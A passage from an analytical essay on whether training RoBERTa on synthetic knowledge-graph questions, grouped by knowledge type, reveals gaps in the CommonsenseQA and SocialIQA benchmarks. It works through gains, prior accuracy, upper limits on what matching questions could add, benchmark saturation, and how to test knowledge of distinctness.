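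The table also shows that knowledge type and source are hard to separate. ATOMIC supplies about 93% of the quality facts, 92% of the desire/goal facts and 82% of the temporal facts in these four sources. The quality set is therefore mostly about people's traits, such as being considerate or lazy, with few facts about objects, such as ice being cold. A model trained on any of these types also sees ATOMIC's short scenes about people, and SocialIQA's scenes came from ATOMIC.

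The model had not seen the facts behind SocialIQA's test questions, because the experiment followed ATOMIC's published division into training and test facts, which SocialIQA shares. The other graphs had no such division, so Ilievski and colleagues held back a random 5% of each type's questions. Many of the ConceptNet triples that workers used to write CommonsenseQA's questions were therefore probably in the training material, in a much simpler form. This could raise the gains on CommonsenseQA for types that supplied many of its questions.

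### The gains

The study trained each model three times with different random seeds, which change the order of the training questions and other details of training that are left to chance. The gains below are average scores minus the baselines, in percentage points. The ± figures are 95% intervals that account for random variation between training runs, but not for uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions.

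| Trained on | Gain on CommonsenseQA | Gain on SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| utility | 22.4 (±1.0) | 7.5 (±0.7) |
| temporal | 22.3 (±0.3) | 15.3 (±0.9) |
| quality | 20.7 (±0.5) | 12.7 (±0.7) |
| desire/goal | 20.0 (±1.8) | 12.7 (±0.6) |
| spatial | 18.3 (±0.2) | 5.8 (±0.3) |
| part-whole | 18.0 (±1.4) | 5.3 (±1.9) |
| taxonomic | 17.6 (±1.4) | 4.9 (±1.6) |
| similarity | 16.4 (±0.8) | 6.2 (±0.6) |
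| relational-other | 13.2 (±1.7) | 4.0 (±1.7) |
| distinctness | 12.2 (±0.5) | 2.9 (±1.5) |
| lexical | 4.9 (±2.9) | 1.7 (±0.4) |
| creation | 4.9 (±1.1) | 0.5 (±0.2) |
| all twelve types | 21.2 (±1.4) | 13.7 (±0.7) |

Every type helped on both benchmarks, though some only slightly. SocialIQA's development set has 1,954 questions, according to *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), so the half-point gain from creation knowledge amounts to about ten more correct answers, and the gain from temporal knowledge to about 300.

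On SocialIQA, the ranking of knowledge types by improvement is roughly what the question templates would predict. Training on temporal, desire/goal or quality knowledge, the three types among the benchmark's source labels, raised the score by 12.7 to 15.3 points. Training on one of the other nine types still raised it by 4.3 points on average. Either some questions require more kinds of knowledge than their templates suggest, or practice with multiple-choice questions adds a few points whatever the subject.

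The gains on CommonsenseQA match the source labels much less closely. Nearly half of its questions came from AtLocation, but spatial knowledge ranks only fifth in the table. Utility knowledge ranks first, although CapableOf, the only utility relation among the ten most common, supplied 9.4% of the questions. The skill labels fit somewhat better, since 18% of the questions in the sample of 100 required knowing what something is for.

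Training-set size mostly does not explain the ranking. The spatial set is a fifth of the size of the lexical set, but training on it produced more than three times the gain on both benchmarks. The temporal and taxonomic sets were similar in size, but the temporal set produced three times the gain on SocialIQA. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of size by training RoBERTa-large on equally large samples of the five knowledge types with the most material. On SocialIQA, the gains were 15.0 points for temporal, 13.6 for desire/goal, 11.2 for quality, 4.2 for relational-other and 3.7 for taxonomic knowledge, close to the 2021 figures. Spatial, distinctness and creation knowledge were too scarce to include, so the test does not cover their gains.

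### When one type beat all of them together

Three results in the table look odd because training on one knowledge type produced a larger gain than training on all twelve. On CommonsenseQA, utility knowledge alone and temporal knowledge alone each gained about a point more. On SocialIQA, temporal knowledge alone gained 15.3 points, against 13.7 for all twelve types. The training data for all twelve types included the same temporal questions, plus more than a million others.

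Ilievski and colleagues suggest that knowledge unrelated to social reasoning may make a model worse at SocialIQA. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained one RoBERTa-large on four whole graphs at once. The combined model got some questions wrong that all the single-graph models had answered correctly, which they call interference. They then trained a small separate module for each graph, left the rest of the model unchanged, and added a component that learned how to weigh the modules. This version scored 66.6% on SocialIQA, against 62.2% for the single combined model, and 68.2% on CommonsenseQA, against 66.0%. Mixing sources in one model therefore seems to lower its scores.

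However, the 2021 differences are small, and the intervals for the competing runs overlap or touch. The result also didn't hold up well in the equal-sample comparison, where RoBERTa-large gained 16.3 points on SocialIQA and 21.4 on CommonsenseQA from a random sample of all the material, more than from a sample of any single type. T5-large did slightly better on CommonsenseQA with temporal questions than with the random sample. A one-point lead from training on utility questions is weak evidence that a benchmark consists mainly of such questions.

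### Which questions improved

A gain over a whole benchmark combines results from every kind of question, so Ilievski and colleagues also scored each trained model separately on each type. For CommonsenseQA, they grouped the questions by the ConceptNet relation between the question concept and the correct answer, and left out groups with fewer than 20 questions. For SocialIQA, they inferred the ATOMIC relation from the question's wording. *COSMO* (2020) gives a mapping of this kind, in which, for example, "Why did AGENT do this?" corresponds to xIntent and "What does AGENT need to do before this?" corresponds to xNeed.

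If training on a knowledge type helps because of the knowledge itself, the gains should be concentrated in questions that need that knowledge. On SocialIQA, they largely were. Desire/goal training clearly helped with questions about what people want and why they act, quality training with descriptions of people, and temporal training with prerequisites and how other people react or are affected. The match was closest for xIntent (why people act) and xNeed (prerequisites). Most of the twelve types helped very little with these questions, but desire/goal training helped a great deal with xIntent, as did temporal training with xNeed.

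This is the study's best evidence that knowledge type matters separately from source. Quality, desire/goal and temporal facts all come mostly from ATOMIC. If the model had only adapted to ATOMIC's style, all three should have helped about equally with every SocialIQA question.

In one question from Zhang and colleagues, Jan went out with Quinn's friends and had a great time, and the model must say what Jan needed to do beforehand. The options are to get dressed, to cancel her plans, and to see Quinn's friends again. Of their models trained on a single knowledge type, only the temporal one chose getting dressed. Seeing the friends again would be the right answer if the question asked what Jan might want to do next. A model that picks the option most closely associated with the scene would choose it, which may explain the other models' errors.

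The training templates support the same conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' list, the templates for xIntent and xNeed begin with "Before", as in "Before, PersonX needed to". The template for descriptions has no direction in time, and the other six concern what follows the event. So only xIntent and xNeed require the model to infer what came before an event, and only the desire/goal and temporal sets contain ATOMIC questions of this kind. This would explain why other training hardly helped. It would also mean that part of the large gain comes from learning to respond to the word "before", which is narrower than knowing why people act. The published results can't show how much of the gain comes from each.

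The pattern was much weaker on CommonsenseQA. Temporal training gave one of the largest improvements on questions from Causes, and desire/goal training did the same for questions from Desires. But utility training helped more with questions from Antonym than distinctness training did. Ilievski and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge types may not be cleanly separated. The question labels could equally be the problem, because workers who wrote from an Antonym triple often produced a question about something else, like the one about the airline and its unhappy passenger.

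### From small gains to missing questions

Ilievski and colleagues infer evaluation gaps for distinctness and spatial knowledge from these gains. In their discussion, they write cautiously that the two types "contribute little or not at all", which "can be an indicator of gaps in current evaluation", and that new benchmarks should ideally fill the gaps. In their closing section, they more firmly treat the impact of a type as an indicator of how well current benchmarks cover it.

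The researchers attach one condition, that the relations in today's knowledge sources are enough to express the knowledge that matters. If the relational-other category contains further types that have not been separated out, as they suspect it might, an experiment of this design could not detect that a benchmark neglects them.

The paper is inconsistent about which knowledge types fall short. The abstract lists distinctness and lexical knowledge as having little impact, but the discussion of evaluation gaps lists distinctness and spatial knowledge. For lexical knowledge, the researchers favor the explanation that RoBERTa already had it. They conclude that a type's impact depends on both how well it matches the task and how new it is to the model, but they consider only the match when they infer a gap in evaluation.

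Their own results also fit the description "little or not at all" poorly. Spatial knowledge gained 18.3 points on CommonsenseQA, more than part-whole, taxonomic or similarity knowledge, none of which they list as neglected. Distinctness gained 12.2 points. Both did much worse on SocialIQA, but that is expected, because SocialIQA was built from ATOMIC's relations and has few questions about opposites or places. The word "consistently" therefore rests on two benchmarks, and SocialIQA was never meant to test either type, while almost half of the questions in CommonsenseQA came from a spatial relation.

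## What a small gain can mean: lexical and creation knowledge

Ilievski and colleagues inferred from small gains that the benchmarks had few questions about certain types of knowledge. But a gain can be small for at least five reasons: the model may already know that type of knowledge, so training adds little; the training set may be too small; the form of the synthetic questions may not prepare the model for the benchmark; the model may already answer nearly every benchmark question correctly; or the benchmark may really have few questions of that type. The inference holds only in the last case.

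Lexical and creation knowledge gave the two smallest gains on both benchmarks, and they illustrate the first two causes. On CommonsenseQA, both trained models scored 49.9%, which is 4.9 points above the baseline. The lexical model trained on 107,861 questions and the creation model on 304.

### Lexical knowledge: the model mostly had it

Before training RoBERTa on the synthetic questions, Ilievski and colleagues tested it on those they had held back from each type. It answered 90.1% of the 5,677 lexical questions correctly, against 33% for guessing. They found this unsurprising. RoBERTa learned by filling in hidden words in ordinary text, which requires knowing that "slept" goes with "sleep". Under their training method, a question that the model already answers by a clear margin does not change it, so most of the 107,861 lexical training questions probably had no effect.

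An experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests this explanation, though they did not design it to. They ranked synthetic questions of all types by RoBERTa-large's confidence before training, then trained the model on the top 5%. Its score rose by 2.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.1 on SocialIQA, compared with 21.4 and 16.3 points after training on a random 5%. Training on easy questions therefore achieves very little, whatever the knowledge type.

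Training on the 5% of questions at the bottom of the ranking lowered the score on CommonsenseQA from 45.0% to 21.7%, about the level of guessing, and on SocialIQA from 47.3% to 33.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the drop. Many of these questions probably had wrong official answers, and training on them would teach a model to prefer the less sensible option.

Training-set size cannot explain the small lexical gain, because training on the quality set, which was only slightly larger (116,593 questions), raised the CommonsenseQA score by 20.7 points. Prior knowledge doesn't fully explain it either. At an error rate of 9.9%, RoBERTa would have gotten about 10,700 of the lexical training questions wrong before training. Its error rate on spatial questions was 43.1%, but that set is much smaller, so it would have missed about 9,400. RoBERTa therefore had a similar number of mistakes to learn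 from in each set, yet spatial training raised its score by 18.3 points. Perhaps the lexical questions it missed were mostly bad questions, or practice with word forms carries over poorly to questions about everyday situations.

CommonsenseQA also has few lexical questions. No lexical relation is among its ten most common source labels, so lexical triples supplied at most 4% of the questions. It would be odd to call this an evaluation gap, because reading any question in English requires knowing word forms, even in a benchmark with no lexical questions.

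### Creation knowledge: too little to learn from or to test with

ConceptNet and Wikidata hold only about 500 creation facts between them. After filtering, these gave the 304 training questions and another 17 held-back ones.

RoBERTa answered 14 of the 17 creation questions (82.4%) correctly before training. This is the second-highest prior accuracy of any type, but one more or fewer correct answer would change it by 5.9 points. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 59% to 94%, which includes the prior accuracies of lexical, distinctness, utility, part-whole and similarity knowledge. This result can't show whether RoBERTa already knew these facts.

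Zhang and colleagues tested how much training material is enough by using samples of 1% to 100% of their synthetic questions. On one of their tests, PhysicalIQA, a benchmark of two-option questions about handling physical objects, RoBERTa-large's score rose from 67.6% to about 71.1% with 1% of the material and to about 72.4% with 5%, then fell back to 67.0% with all of it. If their pool was about as large as the 2021 study's 1.68 million training questions, 1% is about 17,000 questions. By that standard, the spatial and distinctness sets, with just over 20,000 questions each, were probably large enough, but the creation set was less than a fiftieth the size of either.

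The creation result therefore shows a shortage in the knowledge graphs and is not evidence about CommonsenseQA's coverage. The 4.9-point gain may not come from creation knowledge, since the training run's 50 or so updates could have taught the model a little about choosing between options. A simple check would be to train on 304 questions from each of the other types. If those runs also gained about five points, the creation run's gain would not be evidence about creation in particular.

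### Prior accuracy for the other types

The table lists RoBERTa's prior accuracy for every type, with the number of held-back questions behind each figure.

| Knowledge type | Prior accuracy | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| lexical | 90.1% | 5,677 |
| creation | 82.4% | 17 |
| distinctness | 77.3% | 1,068 |
| utility | 67.9% | 3,362 |
| part-whole | 67.5% | 4,620 |
| similarity | 65.6% | 8,768 |
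| taxonomic | 57.0% | 17,927 |
| spatial | 56.9% | 1,144 |
| desire/goal | 48.0% | 20,912 |
| temporal | 47.2% | 31,587 |
| quality | 45.5% | 12,492 |
| relational-other | 37.6% | 12,777 |

Training on the types of knowledge that RoBERTa already knew well tended to produce smaller gains. Across the twelve types, the correlation between prior accuracy and the gain on CommonsenseQA is −0.68, or −0.86 if relational-other is left out. RoBERTa had the lowest prior accuracy on relational-other, but training on it added only 13.2 points. Ilievski and colleagues suspect that its questions are noisier than the rest and that ordinary text seldom contains such facts. Utility is also an exception, because RoBERTa already answered two thirds of the utility questions correctly, yet utility training produced the largest gain.

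Prior accuracy also depends on where the questions come from. Ma and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large answered 45.9% of the synthetic questions from ATOMIC correctly and 64.5% of those from the other graphs. Quality, temporal and desire/goal, the three types that come mostly from ATOMIC, have prior accuracies between 45.5% and 48.0%. These low figures may reflect the difficulty of ATOMIC's questions as much as a lack of knowledge of any one type. Ilievski and colleagues make the same point, but elsewhere they treat the large gain for quality as a sign that knowledge of object qualities was new to the model, although about 93% of the quality facts come from ATOMIC and describe people.

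A score below 100% doesn't always leave room to improve. In Ma and colleagues' check, people agreed with the official answer to only about 80% of the synthetic questions. If that rate holds for distinctness, a model scoring 77.3% had little left to learn from the questions in that form.

Finally, the gain formula needs a₀, the model's accuracy on the benchmark questions that require a given type of knowledge. Prior accuracy is instead measured on synthetic questions with random distractors, and these questions are usually easier. A model that can choose "cold" over "embedded software" as the opposite of "hot" may still fail a harder question about opposites.

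### The most that matching knowledge could add

Even without a₀, the published figures set an upper limit on what knowledge of one type can contribute. Suppose a type makes up a share s of the benchmark's questions, and the model already answers a fraction a of them correctly. Training on that type can at best correct all the remaining ones. The share of questions that go from wrong to right is then s × (1 − a), so

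gain from matching questions ≤ 100 × s × (1 − a) percentage points.

For example, the PartOf relation supplied 1.6% of CommonsenseQA's questions, and RoBERTa's baseline accuracy on the benchmark was 45.0%. Perfect knowledge of parts would add at most 0.9 points (100 × 0.016 × 0.55), but part-whole training added 18.0 points.

The next table does this for the seven types that are among the ten most common source labels. The shares come from Talmor and colleagues and the gains from Ilievski and colleagues.

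| Knowledge type | Relations counted | Share of questions | Most that matching questions could add | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spatial | AtLocation | 47.3% | 26.0 | 18.3 |
| temporal | Causes, HasSubevent, HasPrerequisite | 24.2% | 13.3 | 22.3 |
| utility | CapableOf | 9.4% | 5.2 | 22.4 |
| distinctness | Antonym | 8.5% | 4.7 | 12.2 |
| desire/goal | CausesDesire, Desires | 3.8% | 2.1 | 20.0 |
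| part-whole | PartOf | 1.6% | 0.9 | 18.0 |
| quality | HasProperty | 1.2% | 0.7 | 20.7 |

Only the spatial gain is within its limit. At least 20 of the 20.7 points gained for quality came from questions with other source labels. Share and gain are also almost uncorrelated (0.04) across these seven types.

This calculation uses published figures, and nobody has tested it experimentally. It assumes that the shares for the whole benchmark hold for the development questions on which the researchers measured the gains. It also assumes that RoBERTa started at 45% on every type, but this matters little. If the model had started at 0% on a type, the limit would equal the share itself, and five of the seven gains would still exceed it. The 12 minor relations could add at most 2.2 points to any row, even if all their questions belonged to one type.

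The 0.9-point limit for part-whole knowledge assumes that a question's source label names the knowledge it needs, but it may not. According to the skill labels, 23% of the sampled questions needed knowledge of parts, which raises the limit to 12.7 points. That is still below the observed gain of 18.0, and reaching it would require the model to get every such question right after training. RoBERTa-large reaches only 78.5% on CommonsenseQA when it trains on the benchmark's own questions. If part-whole training took the model to that level on the questions that need knowledge of parts, it would contribute 7.7 points. The same calculation gives 13.7 points for spatial knowledge, against an observed gain of 18.3; 6.0 for purposes, against 22.4; and 5.7 for class membership, against 17.6. On these assumptions, the matching knowledge accounts for less than half of the gain for every type except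 spatial.

### Where the rest of the gain comes from

Gains don't measure coverage, because they vary widely between models trained on the same material, even though the benchmark's questions stay the same. When Ma and colleagues trained two models on synthetic questions from all their graphs together, the CommonsenseQA score rose by 7.2 points for GPT-2-large and by 22.4 for RoBERTa-large. Shi and colleagues used the same kind of material on the newer DeBERTa-v3-large, and its score rose by 43.1 points.

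DeBERTa's large gain is mostly due to its low start. It scored 25.4% before training, little better than guessing, and 68.5% afterwards, close to RoBERTa's 67.4%. Scoring options by the probability of hidden words probably works badly for DeBERTa until training adapts it, since it seems unlikely that DeBERTa had almost no everyday knowledge while RoBERTa had plenty. Training on a random third of the questions produced the same 68.5% as training on the full set, which also suggests that the model was learning a skill more than a long list of facts.

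Newer evidence suggests that models can gain a lot without any new facts. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to pick the answer they would have reached after writing out their reasoning. They used neither official answers nor a stronger model as a teacher. Accuracy on their own mixed benchmark rose from 61.4% to 71.9% for a small model and from 73.8% to 79.2% for a larger one. Some of the rise may come from restricting the trained models to valid options.

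The benefit of this kind of training depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues compared equally large training samples on five benchmarks. Two of them, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, come from knowledge graphs that were also in the training material, which they call high domain overlap. The other three were built independently of the graphs. The table shows RoBERTa-large's gains from a random 5% sample of all question types and from an equally large sample of only taxonomic questions.

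| Benchmark | Task | Gain from all types | Gain from taxonomic questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | everyday questions, five options | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| SocialIQA | motives and reactions, three options | 16.3 | 3.7 |
| Abductive NLI | what best explains how a story ended | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| PhysicalIQA | how to do physical tasks | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| WinoGrande | whom or what a sentence refers to | 2.5 | 0.5 |

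Taxonomic questions help a great deal on CommonsenseQA and very little on the other four benchmarks, which suggests that they don't teach a general skill of answering multiple-choice questions. The form of the questions is a more likely explanation for the CommonsenseQA gain than shared facts. CommonsenseQA's options are short concept phrases, 1.5 words on average, much like those in the synthetic questions, and RoBERTa may need only a little practice to compare such phrases sensibly. Shared facts can't be the main reason, since ATOMIC's facts about people have little to do with ConceptNet but still raised the CommonsenseQA score by 19.2 points.

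Zhang and colleagues examined the form of the options directly, but only on PhysicalIQA, whose questions they divided into four groups by how many words the two options share. After training on 5% of the material, RoBERTa-large improved by 6.7 points on the questions with the least similar options and by 8.5 on the next group, but got 0.5 points worse on those with the most similar options. This makes sense, because the synthetic questions have options with few words in common. CommonsenseQA's short options seldom share words either, whereas a SocialIQA question may offer "wait for the package" and "wait for the computer".

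According to the abstract, synthetic training works best for benchmarks with low domain overlap and for questions with short answers, but this seems to describe where T5-3b, a model eight times as large as RoBERTa-large, had its widest lead over it. T5-3b beat RoBERTa-large by 6.7 points on the low-overlap benchmarks and by 2.6 on the others. RoBERTa-large's own gains showed the opposite pattern. It gained far more on the two benchmarks with high overlap, and on PhysicalIQA it gained 6.7 points on the longest answers and 3.7 on the shortest. The RoBERTa figures are the relevant ones for the 2021 experiment, which used RoBERTa.

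Accuracy had no clear relation to how common the words in the options are in the training material. This counts against the idea that the models simply learned the benchmark's vocabulary.

### Why the inference works better on SocialIQA

On SocialIQA, gains follow coverage to some extent. Based on the question shares that Sap and colleagues published and RoBERTa's baseline of 47.3%, matching questions could add at most 23.2 points for temporal knowledge, 21.6 for desire/goal and 7.9 for quality. The observed gains were 15.3, 12.7 and 12.7 points, respectively. Only quality exceeds its limit, and the excess of 4.8 points is close to the 4.3 points gained on average from training on the nine types with no questions among the source labels.

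Much of this difference between the two benchmarks comes from how people wrote the questions. SocialIQA's question writers worked from templates that fix the relation, while CommonsenseQA's writers did not see the relation.

Many of SocialIQA's distractors answer another question about the same scene, so several options fit the scene and a model gains little from merely learning to pick the best-fitting one. This keeps the general effect of practice small and makes the effect of the matching knowledge easier to see.

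Even so, the small gains on SocialIQA add little information, because its list of templates already shows, without any model training, that the benchmark has no questions written from location triples.

### Reading the three numbers together

Gain, prior accuracy and coverage together rule out several possible causes of a small or large gain, though no single number is enough to identify the cause. The table gives the most plausible interpretation for CommonsenseQA and a control experiment that could confirm or refute it. The shares in the table are based on source labels, and "at most 4%" means that no relation of that type is among the ten most common.

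| Knowledge type | Gain | Prior accuracy | Share of questions | Most plausible reading | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lexical | 4.9 | 90.1% | at most 4% | mostly known already | train only on questions the model missed |
| creation | 4.9 | 82.4% (14 of 17) | at most 4% | too little material to tell | train on 304 questions of each other type |
| distinctness | 12.2 | 77.3% | 8.5% | partly known, coverage uncertain | accuracy on questions that really need it |
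| relational-other | 13.2 | 37.6% | at most 4% | vague or faulty training questions | have people answer a sample |
| part-whole | 18.0 | 67.5% | 1.6% | practice, plus needs that the label hides | true facts on a subject the benchmark never touches |
| spatial | 18.3 | 56.9% | 47.3% | matching knowledge, practice or both | accuracy on location questions and on others |
| quality | 20.7 | 45.5% | 1.2% | practice with ATOMIC's scenes | separate facts about people from facts about objects |

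The distinctness row matters most for the 2021 inference, but the numbers don't settle whether that inference is right. The gain could be moderate because the model knew most opposites, because the questions don't test opposites despite their label, or for both reasons.

A common way to tell whether a gain comes from knowledge or practice is to repeat the training with nonsense in place of facts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, did this for a different technique, in which a program looks up facts about the things a text mentions and feeds them to the model along with the text. They replaced the matching facts with random ones, then with random numbers. On a task of picking out medical terms in text, the model scored 92.5 out of 100 without added knowledge, 94.0 with matching facts, 93.9 with random facts and 93.8 with random numbers. Across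 12 datasets, matching facts were generally no better than random ones.

None of those datasets was a commonsense benchmark, and the models received the facts both in training and while answering. The same effect may also occur in commonsense question answering. *Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores unexpectedly improved in one setting when the model received irrelevant information from a knowledge graph.

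Nonsense triples could be a misleading control in an experiment like the 2021 one. If researchers scrambled the triples, so that butter belongs in a cloud, and trained RoBERTa to prefer that answer, the model would learn to choose implausible options. Zhang and colleagues' results for the bottom 5% suggest that this can push a score down to the level of guessing. Real triples would then look very valuable by comparison, even if they taught the model only to choose plausible options. A fairer control would use true facts on a subject that never appears in the benchmark, such as which minerals contain iron. The difference between the gain from those facts and the gain from spatial triples would be a better estimate of what spatial knowledge adds.

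Equal-sized training sets are easier to arrange. Every type except creation has more than 20,000 training questions, so eleven of the twelve types could each have a set of 20,000, including spatial and distinctness, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their comparison.

Accuracy on each type of question, before and after training, comes closest to measuring a₀ and a₁ directly. But for CommonsenseQA, Ilievski and colleagues grouped questions by source relation, which often doesn't describe what a question requires. The smallest groups they kept had 20 questions, so one answer changes accuracy by five percentage points. This makes the method least precise for rare types, where researchers would look for evaluation gaps.

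### When the model is near the top of the benchmark

RoBERTa started at 45.0% on CommonsenseQA, where people score 88.9%, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain any small gain in 2021. Researchers who repeated the experiment with a current model would have less room.

In 2023, Shi and colleagues measured 74.5% for ChatGPT on CommonsenseQA. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, report about 82% to 84% for two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B. Duan and colleagues tested decision models, which pick an option in a single step without writing out reasoning, on 200 CommonsenseQA questions. The best of these scored between 88.5% and 91.0%, which is about the human level.

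*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) treats a benchmark as saturated once a model reaches 80%, and finds that nearly all the pre-2025 reasoning benchmarks it surveyed had passed that mark. CommonsenseQA easily meets this definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) sets a stricter condition: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed score. Duan and colleagues' sample meets this condition, though it has only 200 questions. At that size, a score of 91.0% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%, which includes both the lower end of their top scores and the human score.

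For a model that starts at 90%, the upper limit on the gain from perfect spatial knowledge is 4.7 points, compared with 26.0 for RoBERTa. The limit is 0.9 points for opposites and 0.2 for parts, which is two or three of the 1,221 questions in the development set. In the 2021 study, random variation between training runs gave 95% intervals of ±0.2 to ±2.9 points. Most knowledge types would therefore show a gain too small to detect. Anyone who took small gains as a sign of missing questions would conclude that CommonsenseQA lacks questions on nearly every type of knowledge, including locations, which supplied almost half of its questions.

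The room for improvement is probably smaller still, because some official answers are doubtful. In the sample of CommonsenseQA questions that Palta and colleagues checked, people rated another option above the official answer in 22.4% of cases. If that share held for the whole benchmark, a model that scores 91% would have to choose the official answer over the one people prefer on at least 13% of all questions. It could have learned the question writers' habits or seen the questions before, since they have been public since 2018. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* names such contamination as one possible reason why models score well on old benchmarks and then worse on new ones.

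Researchers could avoid the ceiling by using a weaker model, which would leave room for gains but show little about the models people use now. They could also keep only the questions that strong models still get wrong. But a large share of those questions probably have ambiguous or mistaken official answers, and training a model to give those answers would teach it the mistakes.

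## Distinctness: small gains and few real tests

Distinctness, the knowledge of which things are not the same, is the only type that Ilievski and colleagues call neglected in both their abstract and their discussion. Training on it produced the third-smallest gain on both benchmarks, 12.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.9 on SocialIQA. Before any training, RoBERTa answered 77.3% of the synthetic distinctness questions correctly. The gains may be small because the model already knew the material or because the benchmarks seldom test it, and the published figures fit both explanations.

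The gain on SocialIQA is about 57 more correct answers on the 1,954 development questions. None of the benchmark's question templates concerns opposites, so distinctness training had little to improve.

Correctly answering every CommonsenseQA question with the source label Antonym would account for less than half of the gain, so the total gain is weak evidence of how the model handles opposites.

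The "already known" explanation rests on a comparison with spatial knowledge. The two training sets are nearly the same size, but before training RoBERTa would have missed about 4,600 of the distinctness questions and about 9,400 of the spatial ones. It had about half as many mistakes to learn from on distinctness, and it gained two thirds as much.

The case that distinctness is not tested rests on the Antonym questions, where utility training helped more than distinctness training. We would expect this result if the questions do not depend on opposites, but also if they do and RoBERTa already knew the opposites, since more training on them would then add nothing.

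The 77.3% is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. For example, the task in a synthetic question might be to pick the opposite of "hot" from "cold" and two words from unrelated antonym triples, such as "guilty" and "upstairs". A model can get this right just because "hot" and "cold" often appear together. A better distractor would be "warm", which is as close to "hot" as "cold" is but isn't its opposite, but random sampling will almost never select it. RoBERTa may therefore have had little knowledge of difference without either the synthetic questions or the benchmark revealing it.

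### Questions written from opposites

Talmor and colleagues list the question about a passenger's bad flight under Antonym. The worker who wrote it evidently saw three opposites of "bad" and had to write a question that only one of them fits, so being the opposite of "bad" was not enough to determine the answer.

This is true of every question written from an Antonym triple, because the construction method gives four of the five options the same relation to the question concept. A model that knew every antonym in ConceptNet could at best rule out the fifth option, which a worker wrote, raising its chance of guessing right from 20% to 25%.

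Some Antonym questions might still need knowledge of difference for another reason, but the skill labels can't be used to tell how many, because the list that Talmor and colleagues used for their sample of 100 has no category for opposites or difference. The only published figure for the coverage of distinctness is the 8.5% share of source labels.

These questions do seem to be hard. In *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding*, Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2020) trained a system on CommonsenseQA that used BERT to read the question with each option and then compared the options. It answered 64.1% of the development questions correctly but only 55.4% of the 92 Antonym questions, the lowest score among the eight types they list. They also built four versions with extra knowledge from ConceptNet, from ATOMIC, or from both ConceptNet and the sentences it was originally built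 from. Antonym questions had the lowest score in three of those four.

| Version of the system | Antonym questions | Location questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added knowledge | 55.4% | 64.9% | 64.1% |
| ConceptNet triples supplied with each question | 60.9% | 67.4% | 67.3% |
| trained first on ConceptNet's source sentences | 60.9% | 68.8% | 65.2% |
| trained first on ATOMIC | 52.2% | 62.8% | 61.2% |
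| source sentences and triples together | 59.8% | 71.6% | 69.0% |

With 92 questions, the 95% range around 55.4% runs from about 45% to 65%, so the first row alone would be weak evidence. Every row uses the same questions, so the five rows together provide less evidence than five separate tests would.

Oltramari and colleagues noticed that many Antonym questions contain negations, and they suspected that the models could not reason over negated sentences. In a later chapter, *Generalizable Neuro-symbolic Systems for Commonsense Question Answering*, Oltramari, Francis and colleagues (2022) described the questions as typically negated. Neither text gives a count. Talmor and colleagues' examples suggest otherwise, since the flight question has no negation and the one negated example, about where a person would not want a fox, came from AtLocation. Somebody could settle this by sorting all 1,221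 development questions by whether they contain a negation and comparing accuracy inside and outside the Antonym group. If negation makes the Antonym questions hard, the negated location questions should be hard too.

### A cluster of opposites

One result in the 2021 study appears to show that RoBERTa represents distinctness unusually clearly. Ilievski and colleagues turned the facts in their merged knowledge graph into sentences, using a template for each relation. RoBERTa-large converted each sentence into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that is similar for similar sentences. A standard algorithm then sorted the embeddings into 13 groups without any information about the knowledge types.

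Overall the groups matched the knowledge types poorly, with an agreement of 0.235 (1 means identical sorting and 0 means chance), but distinctness was the exception. In a random sample of 5,000 facts, one group had 390 members, of which 360 (92%) were distinctness facts, mostly antonyms. The overlap between that group and the distinctness type, measured as the facts in both divided by the facts in either, was 0.92. By these figures, the group caught all but about three of the distinctness facts in the sample. The next-best match was similarity, with an overlap of 0.45.

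Much of this may come from the templates. Every antonym fact becomes a sentence with the same linking words, such as "hot is the opposite of cold". An embedding that registers those words will group such sentences whatever the two concepts are, so "hot is the opposite of butter" would probably land in the same group. Adding false antonyms to the sample would test this. The template can't be the whole explanation, because RelatedTo facts also share one relation but scattered over several groups. Vocabulary probably contributed too, since many concepts in the distinctness group were numbers, such as "twenty-eighth" from Roget's thesaurus. Roget's supplies about 92% of the distinctness facts in the merged graph, but the training experiment left it out, so the cluster consists largely of facts that were not used to train RoBERTa for the benchmarks.

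Whatever produced the cluster, each sentence in it already stated that the two things were opposites, so RoBERTa did not have to work that out. Recognizing opposites is much harder without the linking words, as *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) explains. "Happy" and "sad" both occur near words like "person", "feeling" and "day", so models that learn from context place them close together, which makes them hard to tell from synonyms.

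Some knowledge of opposites may amount to remembering pairs of words. English speakers oppose "big" to "little" and "large" to "small", but seldom "large" to "little", although the meanings would allow it. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026), a simple baseline that gives each word one embedding regardless of context did better on antonymy than three language models. The suggested reason is that opposition depends more on the particular words than other relations do. A model could remember such pairs well and still be unable to say what follows from the difference between the words.

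Embeddings can also fail to reflect how clearly two concepts are distinguished. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) had six image generators draw 30 pairs of near-synonyms. It then measured whether embeddings of the pictures separated the two concepts, and whether a model that reads images could pick the right concept from the two. Guessing scores 50% on both measures. Pictures from Qwen-Image scored 51.7% on embedding separation and 90.6% on picking the right concept, while those from NextStep-1.1 scored 88.3% and 72.8%. The test used pictures, not questions, so it supports only the general point that one measure is a poor substitute for the other.

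### What a real test would ask

A test of distinctness needs options that are close in meaning, so that association does not give away the answer. It also needs to ask for an exclusion, the step from "it is A" to "so it cannot be B", and some of its questions should contain a negation. Here is an invented question with all of these:

*An inspector visits a restaurant to see how the kitchen stores raw chicken. Which of these is the inspector not there to deal with: food safety, food security, hygiene or spoilage?*

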